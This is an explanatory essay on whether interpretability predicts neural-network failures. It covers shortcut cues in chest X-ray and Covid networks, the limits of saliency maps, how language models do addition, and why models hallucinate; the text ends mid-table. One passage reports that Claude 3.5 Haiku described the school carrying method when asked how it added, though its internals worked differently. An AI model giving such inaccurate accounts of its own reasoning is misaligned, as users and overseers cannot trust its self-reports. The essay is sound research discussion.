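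The point about retesting is strong, but it depends on having cases with known answers. A mammogram with no visible tumour can be confirmed as negative only after a year or two without cancer. A company can also replace its network every few months, whereas a drug like lithium is the same substance it was fifty years ago. The full results of the Swedish trial appeared three years after the last woman entered it, and they are evidence about the system the radiologists used at the time. London's proposal for continued checks would cover new versions, but a quick check on stored images is much weaker evidence than the original trial.

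Lithium is also less mysterious than the comparison suggests. Doctors can't explain why it helps, but they can explain fairly well how it comes to harm people. It is poisonous at blood levels not far above the useful ones, and the kidneys remove it from the body, so doctors watch for trouble in patients who have kidney disease, become dehydrated or take certain drugs for high blood pressure. They also measure the level in the blood and adjust the dose. London is right that a treatment can be worth using before anyone knows how it works. But doctors who prescribe lithium don't rely on trials alone to keep patients safe, and a hospital that installs an unexplained network usually has no comparable knowledge of what makes it fail.

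## Chest X-ray networks that relied on the wrong cues

Researchers have found what makes one group of medical networks fail. When a lung collapses, air fills the space between it and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The drain shows up on later X-rays, so a network can find many of the collapsed lungs in a hospital's archive by detecting the tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network scored 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on X-rays without them. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the network did worse on the patients who might still need a diagnosis.

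These scores are *AUCs* (areas under the curve). An AUC is the chance that a network assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The drain is a *shortcut*, a cue that a network comes to rely on and that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in general. During training, a network can reduce its errors as much by detecting the drain as by detecting the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Testing on more images from the same archive would not expose the problem, so it is a systematic error in Scorzato's sense.

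### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested each on X-rays from patients who were not in its training data. The table gives the AUCs.

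| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored an excellent 0.931, but only when the test mixed images from the two. At either hospital alone, it did about as well as the network trained only there. The mixed test gave a higher score because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could estimate the risk much better by recognising the hospital.

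Zech and colleagues found that ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. We can roughly reconstruct this number from the mixed test, where about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If we randomly draw one pneumonia image and one other image, the ranking orders them correctly in 0.92 × 0.80 = 73.6% of draws. In another 24.8%, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half, so the total is 0.736 + 0.248/2 = 0.86.

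The researchers learned that the network did worse elsewhere before they learned why. After the test in Indiana, they trained another network to identify each image's hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. A map of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

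A network also correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%). The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

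None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that information can be present in an image or a network without affecting the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues have better evidence, from an experiment with the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Only the link between hospital and disease had changed, so the network must have used it. The experiment required control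 of the training data but no access to the network's internal activity.

The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, but its score was still the best there. A hospital in Indiana would have been right to choose it over the other two despite its shortcut, as long as it didn't expect a score of 0.931. The experiment with five training sets suggests that a shortcut can also make a network worse at other hospitals, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its scores are imprecise.

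### Covid-19 networks

In 2020 many research groups announced networks that could detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that several groups had taken their images of Covid patients from one source and their other images from another. Even a trivial difference between the sources would then separate the sick from the healthy.

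DeGrave and colleagues assembled a similar dataset and trained a typical network on it. The Covid images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and the rest were the NIH images. The network's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The researchers then trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting less trouble because the images with and without Covid came from the same region. That network scored 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the American and web images.

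Before looking for cues, the researchers checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid. They checked this because journals might have printed only X-rays with obvious signs, while some infected patients in Spain had none.

The researchers then mapped which pixels influenced the networks' predictions. These were sometimes in the lungs, but also in left-right markers, arrows printed on journal figures, and the corners of the image. The researchers also trained networks to redraw healthy X-rays as Covid X-rays and the reverse. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as they should, but the markers and borders also changed.

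Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. For one healthy patient, the network put the chance of Covid at about one in a million. When they replaced the left-right marker with one from a Covid image, the estimate rose to about one half. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. The reverse swap lowered the estimate for the Covid patient only from nearly 100% to about 99%. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the picture multiplied the estimated odds several hundredfold but left the chance below 1%. These edits confirm that the network used these cues, though a few edited images aren't enough to show how many diagnoses depended on them.

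These networks seem to have caused little harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that they were probably used rarely or never in clinical care. At least one network, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

### Could more test sites have replaced the explanation?

The score of 0.76 was enough for a hospital in Valencia to reject the first Covid network. The study of cues was more useful to other hospitals, because it showed that the problem had little to do with Valencia. The network was likely to do badly wherever marker style and patient position did not correlate with the disease, which is almost everywhere. Zech's results similarly suggest that a hospital should retest a network when it buys a new scanner or moves one to another ward. Neither team used its explanation to rank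 new hospitals by risk and then checked the ranking, so we don't know how precise such predictions would be.

A tester with enough hospitals could probably have found the same patterns by recording each hospital's scanners, markers and disease rates and comparing the scores, but this would have required a lot of data. With 39 pneumonia cases, the AUC in Indiana was uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many cases, which at Indiana's rate of one in a hundred means some 15,000 X-rays with known diagnoses from each hospital. According to *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis*, researchers test only a small fraction of published chest X-ray programs at other hospitals.

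A good result at one hospital also doesn't stay valid indefinitely. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a Covid network on patients from a single institution. It scored 0.76 on new patients from the same collection and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which covered a partly different period.

Some shortcuts would go undetected in all of these tests. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that relies on drains might do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient in the emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. They therefore suspect that even the 0.76 in Valencia was partly due to shortcuts. They infer that only a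 minority of the network's performance came from signs of Covid, but they did not measure the share directly.

An ordinary test can expose the drain problem if the tester scores the network separately on patients with and without drains. The tester has to know that drains matter, but not how the network detects them. DeGrave and colleagues first suspected a problem with even less work, by reading how other groups had collected their images.

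### How highlighting methods work, and what they miss

A *saliency map* assigns each pixel a number for its influence on the output. The simplest version measures how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. DeGrave and colleagues used a refinement called expected gradients. It compares the image *x* with reference images *x*′, in their case X-rays without Covid. If *f* is the network's output, the influence of pixel *i* is

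φᵢ = average of (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*,

where the average runs over the reference images and over points on the way from *x*′ to *x*. If *f* were just a weighted sum of the pixels, φᵢ would be the pixel's weight times the difference between its brightness and its average brightness in the reference images. A pixel therefore scores high if the network is sensitive to it and it looks unusual.

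Such a map shows which parts of the image the network is sensitive to, but not what it is detecting there. A highlighted lung may mean that the network has detected disease, or that it has detected the grain of a particular scanner. A cue that covers the whole image, such as its sharpness, has no location to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to test datasets for specific cues of this kind. Tests with these networks showed that sharpness and contrast distinguished the Covid cases in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals.

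In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on networks with shortcuts they had planted. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to all training images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the group linked to that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

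They compared three kinds of explanation. The first was saliency maps. The second ranks the training images by how much each influenced a given prediction, so for a faulty network's prediction on a tagged image, other tagged images should rank high. The third tests a concept that the user defines with examples, such as images with tags. It measures whether internal activity typical of those examples raises the score for a given answer.

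When the researchers gave the faulty network tagged hand X-rays, its saliency maps highlighted the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But the sound network's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 even though that network did not rely on the tag, so the maps give false alarms. If an image has no tag, the map can't highlight one, so a user who has only untagged images gets no clear warning. No saliency method reliably revealed the blur. The concept method detected the tag and the stripes when the user named them, with fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

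The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. They warned some participants about possible false cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
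|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty network one point lower than people who saw none, but their rating of 3 was still the middle of the scale. Those who saw training images also gave the sound network a 3. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method clearly rejected the faulty network. These results don't show whether highlighted images help doctors.

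These results leave the methods with a rather narrow use. Someone who already suspects the tag can paste it onto other images and see whether the network's answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to establish which networks were faulty. This test is more reliable than any of the maps. Explanation methods would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody suspects, but they did poorly at that. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown cues. DeGrave and colleagues got good results from maps, but they already had a suspicion and checked what the maps suggested by editing images.

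### Removing or balancing the cue

If a network uses the hospital to predict disease because disease is more common at one hospital than another, equalising disease rates in the training data is an obvious repair. In Zech's experiment this closed the gap between the two training hospitals and Indiana. It can't work when every Covid image comes from one source and every healthy image from another, because there are no healthy images from the Covid source to add. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital contribute patients with and without the disease. Janizek adds that better data made far more difference than a new network design.

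Engineers can also try to remove the cue from the network's internal activity. In one method, a second network tries to predict the cue from that activity, and training changes the main network to make this harder while keeping its diagnoses accurate. Training minimises

error on the disease − λ × error on the cue,

where λ sets how strongly to suppress the cue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that Zhang (2026) applied a method of this type to images of tissue samples. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review warns against removing everything that varies between hospitals, because some of it may reflect how ill the patients are.

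*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several such repairs, including on chest X-rays where the patient's sex was the misleading cue. Balancing the data and also separating the cue from the disease inside the network worked better than balancing alone. *MIMM-X* (2025) tested methods on two planted cues, sex and age. Balancing and the paper's own method left hardly any trace of either cue in the part of the network that made the diagnosis. After the other methods, a cue could still be guessed correctly more than 60% of the time. But an engineer has to know which cue to balance for, and extending MIMM-X to unknown cues is still future work.

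These repairs all start from a diagnosis of what the network does wrong, though this doesn't necessarily require looking inside it. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) made their diagnosis with an image editor that adds a chosen disease to an X-ray and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. They gave original and edited images to four current networks and found that adding one disease changed the predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass could raise the predicted risk of a hernia. The editor may have caused some of these changes, since it often enlarged the heart when used to make a different edit.

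Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on both real and edited images. It did better at other hospitals on five of the six diseases than a similar network trained only on the real images. The gains on images from a Spanish hospital ranged from large for hernias (0.784 to 0.898) to very small for pneumonia (0.664 to 0.675), and the score for lung masses fell slightly. A network trained on far more data reached 0.877 for pneumonia there, though its training data may have included that hospital's images. Because each edited image contained only one added disease, the network trained on them now tends to underestimate a disease when another is present.

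### Shortcuts in newer networks

Developers increasingly start from a large network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a set of tools for detecting shortcuts, addresses the danger that a shortcut in such a network will spread to everything built on it.

Pedersen and colleagues examined one of these networks, MedCLIP, which learned from X-rays and medical reports. At successive depths in the network, they trained 17 *probes*, small classifiers that use a network's internal activity as input, to detect collapsed lungs. The last probe scored 0.840 on patients with drains and 0.812 on patients without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. The probes grew more confident late in the network and were more confident for patients with drains, as the researchers would expect if MedCLIP relied on a small object such as a tube. They treat this as a sign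 of a shortcut rather than proof.

The small gap is not entirely reassuring either, because the drain labels were unreliable. An automatic program had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. When the researchers looked at five of these images, three that were marked as having no drain did contain one. If such mistakes are common, the comparison mixes images with and without drains and may hide part of the difference.

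A method that finds false cues inside the network might not need such labels. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, and automated the search for features that represent false cues in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They then trained the network to rely less on those features in its diagnoses. This raised accuracy in the group of patients it had diagnosed least accurately to about the highest level possible in their setup. The result is more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues because the search was automatic. But measuring accuracy in that group requires knowing what the false cue is, so it is harder to tell whether the search would find the right features in an archive where nobody knows the cue.

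## Language models that fail at arithmetic and other easy tasks

Shortcuts in an X-ray network are hard to find partly because nobody can list in advance everything the network might respond to. Errors in addition should be easier to study, because the correct answers are known and researchers can test a language model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. If researchers can explain any network well enough to predict which cases it will get wrong, they should be able to do so for a model doing addition.

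Researchers have mostly studied models that answer directly, without writing out steps or calling a calculator. People seldom need a model to add this way, but answering directly keeps the whole calculation inside the network.

### How a model receives a number

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts it into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that GPT-J has a single token for every whole number up to 361, Pythia-6.9B for every number up to 557, and Llama 3.1 8B for every number up to 999. These three models have six to eight billion weights. Gemma 2 9B splits all numbers into single digits.

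The first three models therefore receive 36 as one symbol that contains neither a 3 nor a 6, and they have to learn from examples that it ends in the same digit as 46. They can't directly apply the school method of adding column by column, because it needs separate digits. In longer numbers, the same token can also stand for different amounts. If the program groups digits in threes from the left, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45, so the token 123 stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second.

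### Three accounts of a sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The method, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a stand-in made of 30 million *features*. Each feature tends to be active for something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9, and researchers can trace which features affect which others.

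Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

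There is good evidence for the table entry. The same feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. But a user could not have learned any of this by asking the model. When the researchers asked it how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1.

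Kantamneni and Tegmark give a more mathematical account. In GPT-J, they found that the internal activity for a number *a* closely follows a combination of nine quantities, which are *a* itself and the pairs

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock with *T* hours. To add *b*, the model in effect moves the hand forward *b* hours. For 36 + 59, the four clocks give the following results.

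| Hours on the clock | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95 or 195 |

The ninth quantity, the ordinary size of the number, can rule out 195. The first three clocks are still useful because the hours on the last clock are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight inaccuracy would give a neighbouring number. On the ten-hour clock they are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses circles because circles tolerate such inaccuracies. When they tried to add with a straight-line version of GPT-J's numbers, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

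To test whether GPT-J uses the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number and then inserted the activity for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only what the nine quantities could reproduce raised it by 7.21, so they account for most of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact step in which GPT-J combines the two angles. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of work by the company Goodfire, also describes numbers as positions on circles and addition as rotation.

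Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single method. They studied individual neurons, the units in a layer that each produce one number, mainly in Llama 3 8B. One neuron, for example, becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, that includes the correct answer, 158, and some thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular last digit, and the model reaches the correct answer because many neurons each add a little to its score. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by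 an average of 29 percentage points.

Both papers study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but one describes an algorithm and the other a collection of rules. These descriptions may partly overlap, since a neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 follows a rule and could also be responding to a position on the ten-hour clock. But a user who wanted to know how the model adds would get two different explanations, and would have to find out whether they imply different mistakes.

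### Do the accounts predict which sums fail?

All three accounts mainly describe how models get sums right. To reduce noise, Kantamneni and Tegmark used only correctly answered sums when they inserted activity from one sum into another. Nikankin and colleagues also used only correctly answered sums when they searched for the model's important parts. Lindsey and colleagues report no wrong sums in their section on addition.

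The two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest what a wrong answer would look like. If the model estimated the size of 36 + 59 as 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is 10 too low. Mistakes of this kind are common in GPT-J. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. It got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, compared with 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

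Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J's answers are sometimes 10 too low because it fails to carry. If so, these errors should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they weren't. The researchers then looked at the scores GPT-J gives to all possible answers. These rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which may be why the model answers too low more often than too high and makes more mistakes with large numbers.

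This explains the form of the errors well, and the test that ruled out carrying shows how easily a plausible explanation can be wrong. But a user can't predict from it whether GPT-J will get 36 + 59 wrong. From a list of GPT-J's wrong answers, a user could learn that most are off by 10 and that large numbers are riskier, and could avoid the risky sums without knowing about the circles.

Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain failures more directly, by comparing 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They first tested whether too few neurons had a rule for the failed problems, but those problems had more such neurons on average. They then added up how much the neurons raised the score of the correct answer, and the total was slightly lower on average for the failed problems. Such a small difference is a weak basis for predicting individual failures. Calculating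 the total also requires knowing the correct answer, and someone who knows it doesn't need a warning that the model may get the problem wrong.

These accounts are approximate, which is part of the problem. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's important neurons with their formulas, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. The parts of Llama 3 8B that Nikankin and colleagues identified reproduce 97% of the correct answer's score in additions that the model gets right. These measures cannot be compared directly with an error rate, but an account that leaves out 3% or 25% of a model's normal behaviour could easily leave out whatever causes an error in 2% or 20% of sums.

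Rounding theory, by contrast, bounds the error of each operation before the computer performs it. For whole numbers of this size, the error is zero. Nobody can derive a similar guarantee from the circles or the rules, but one is possible for a network built for the purpose. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add whole numbers. They report that they fully verified its method, including rare cases, and know of no way it fails.

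The sum 99,999 + 1, in which a carry passes through every column, shows why the rare cases matter. If both numbers are random and below 100,000, such a carry occurs in about one sum in 22,000. A tester who tries a thousand random sums will probably never see one, but verification covers this case too. An ordinary adding program has the same advantage and is much simpler, so the result is more interesting as a demonstration that networks can meet this standard than as a way to add.

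### Why 9.11 looked larger than 9.9

In 2024 many people noticed that language models often chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The research lab Transluce examined a Llama model that made this mistake and found active neurons associated with dates, the attacks of September 11 and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9, because 11 follows 9. When the researchers switched such neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

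This is stronger evidence than the list of active neurons alone. A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's opening letter, reports a similar repair. Llama had answered that there were no *r*s in "berry". The reader found that neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates "rupees". After the reader suppressed them, the model answered that there were two.

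Each explanation describes a confusion that a user can understand, and implies which other inputs should cause errors. If the mistake comes from Bible verses, the model should make it less often when comparing 9.85 with 9.9 than when comparing 9.11 with 9.9, because hardly any chapter of the Bible has 85 verses. If the model treats the digits after the point as a whole number, it should make the mistake equally often in both comparisons. A user could test this with a few dozen comparisons, but might not think to do so without the explanation.

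Switching off neurons is less attractive as a repair. Doing so permanently could worsen answers about which of two Bible verses comes first or which of two software versions is newer, where the model needs to put 9.11 after 9.9. The user can instead write 9.90, or ask how many times the letter *r* occurs in "berry". Such rewording might well work, and anyone can try it without access to the inside of the model.

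### Remedies that don't depend on the mechanism

Most people who want correct sums from a language model let it write out its reasoning, use a calculator, or write and run a short program, rather than change its neurons. OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to Wolfram's calculating software and let it run code in 2023, a year before the earliest of the three studies of addition. A calculator gives the right sum whether the model would have failed because of a circle, a missing rule or a confusion with the Bible, so the calculator's makers did not need to know the cause.

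The studies can help explain why writing out the steps works. Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the sums of single digits, and adding column by column turns a long sum into a series of single-digit sums. But teachers have taught children this method for centuries, and someone who knew nothing about neural networks could suggest that a model try it.

Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools and varied how much reasoning each one wrote before answering. On their strictest measure, which counts only consistent success, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no written reasoning and 44.7% with a lot of it. A small amount of reasoning was enough for 78% of the improvement. They found this by changing one setting and counting correct answers.

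Defenders of explanation can reasonably reply that a calculator helps only if the model uses it. A question such as "What is 4,817 + 2,966?" is obviously a sum, but models also add in texts that don't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements, lists of references and a table of a company's costs. The researchers describe one cost in that table, $35,820, as $8,970 more than the previous figure, $26,880, but the correct total is $35,850. Errors of this kind are easy to miss because readers don't think of the table as a sum to check.

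A program that monitored the addition features could detect when a model was adding without having called a calculator, then call one or warn the user. None of the three studies built such a program, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how a model recognises that a text calls for addition. Simpler checks can do much of the same job, since a log of the model's tool calls shows whether it used the calculator, and a spreadsheet can recompute every column of a table. Monitoring the features would be most useful where the text doesn't show the numbers the model added, as with the year of a journal volume. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) looks for the errors themselves in a model's internal activity.

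### Sorting mistakes by cause

Kelly and colleagues also attempted a much coarser diagnosis that required no access to the models' internals. They collected all 5,552 wrong answers that 18 models gave in *Humanity's First Exam*. For each question that a model got wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 read one of the wrong answers, along with the question, the correct answer and any image, and assigned a cause. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). In another 8%, they answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a crucial detail changed.

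A language model may misjudge why another model failed, and Claude Fable 5.2, which sorted the errors by cause, was also one of the 18 models tested. Kelly and colleagues therefore repeated the sorting with Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, and the share of visual errors was 72%, compared with 73% the first time. That share still depends on the test's mix of questions and on the models included. Judging by their error rates, the two weakest models produced a third of all the wrong answers. Someone who uses only one model, or who never sends it pictures, should expect a different share.

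The label "visual perception" also explains little. It doesn't identify which parts of the network misread the picture of the mugs or predict which other pictures the network will misread, but it does suggest which remedy to try. The table shows Gemini 4 Carbon's scores on the strictest measure with little and with much written reasoning.

| Type of question | Little reasoning | Much reasoning | Gain (points) |
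|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 |

At the higher setting, the model wrote an average of 6,616 tokens of reasoning per question across the whole test, compared with 29 at the lower one. A user who pays by the token would gain a lot from the extra reasoning on rule-following tasks, of which plain arithmetic is a small part, but very little on pictures. This may be because a model that has miscounted the mugs starts its reasoning with the wrong number, which a calculator would not correct either.

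However, the table sorts questions by type, not mistakes by cause. A user could have produced it without any diagnosis, by running both settings on a few hundred questions and comparing scores. That trial is still worth running because models differ. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at its lowest and highest settings, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 points at the lower one. Knowing the cause helps more when a task mixes several skills. If a model reads a bar chart and adds up the bars, the total may be wrong because the model misread a bar or because it added badly. A calculator would help only with the addition. A user can find out which step failed by asking for the heights of the bars before the total.

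Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures in which a model made a mistake carrying out a simple procedure on text, nearly all by the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A program that compared the last step with the answer could catch these errors, which more reasoning would not necessarily prevent.

A person may be the best check on a model's answers about pictures. In the same project, people were most accurate on the visual questions and had more trouble with mathematics and logic, while the models did worst on the visual questions. Users who judge a task by how easy it seems to them will therefore tend to trust a model too much with pictures.

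## Language models that state falsehoods

Most of what language models write cannot be checked as quickly as a sum can with a calculator. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

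A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents fluently as fact. Readers can't detect one from the wording, because a model states an invented date in the same way as a correct one. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to how developers train and test models, without examining the internals of any model. Interpretability researchers have found features inside models that suppress or allow an answer depending on whether a name is familiar.

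### Why training produces falsehoods

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then train it further to be a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to falsehoods even if every sentence in the text is true.

Their proof treats the model as a judge of statements. Half of the statements it has to judge are true ones of the kind found in the training text, and half are random falsehoods. The model accepts an answer if it gives that answer a higher probability than 1 divided by the number of possible false answers. Then

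rate of falsehoods ≥ 2 × judging error − (valid answers / false answers) − δ.

A model produces falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements, apart from two corrections that are usually small. The first is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of false ones. The second, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the true text.

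Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 800 people out of 1,000 and has seen nothing about the other 200. For those 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. If people ask about everyone equally often, it gives a false date 19.9% of the time. When the model is used to judge whether a date is true, it accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364, so it rejects every date for the 200 people, including the true ones. It therefore misjudges a fifth of the true statements and none of the false ones, which is 10% overall when half the statements are true. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives twice 10% minus 1/364, or 19.7%, just below the actual rate of 19.9%.

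A model that always answered "I don't know" would produce no falsehoods, but its δ would be large because the training text contains many birthdays. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could predict the text better by adjusting its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only in models that have had no training after pretraining.

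"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many facts a model will have missed from the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This fits the observation that models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, since capitals appear often in training text.

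Some errors are harder to explain by how rarely a fact is mentioned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in many places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A user who checked only rarely mentioned facts would trust references too much.

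### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
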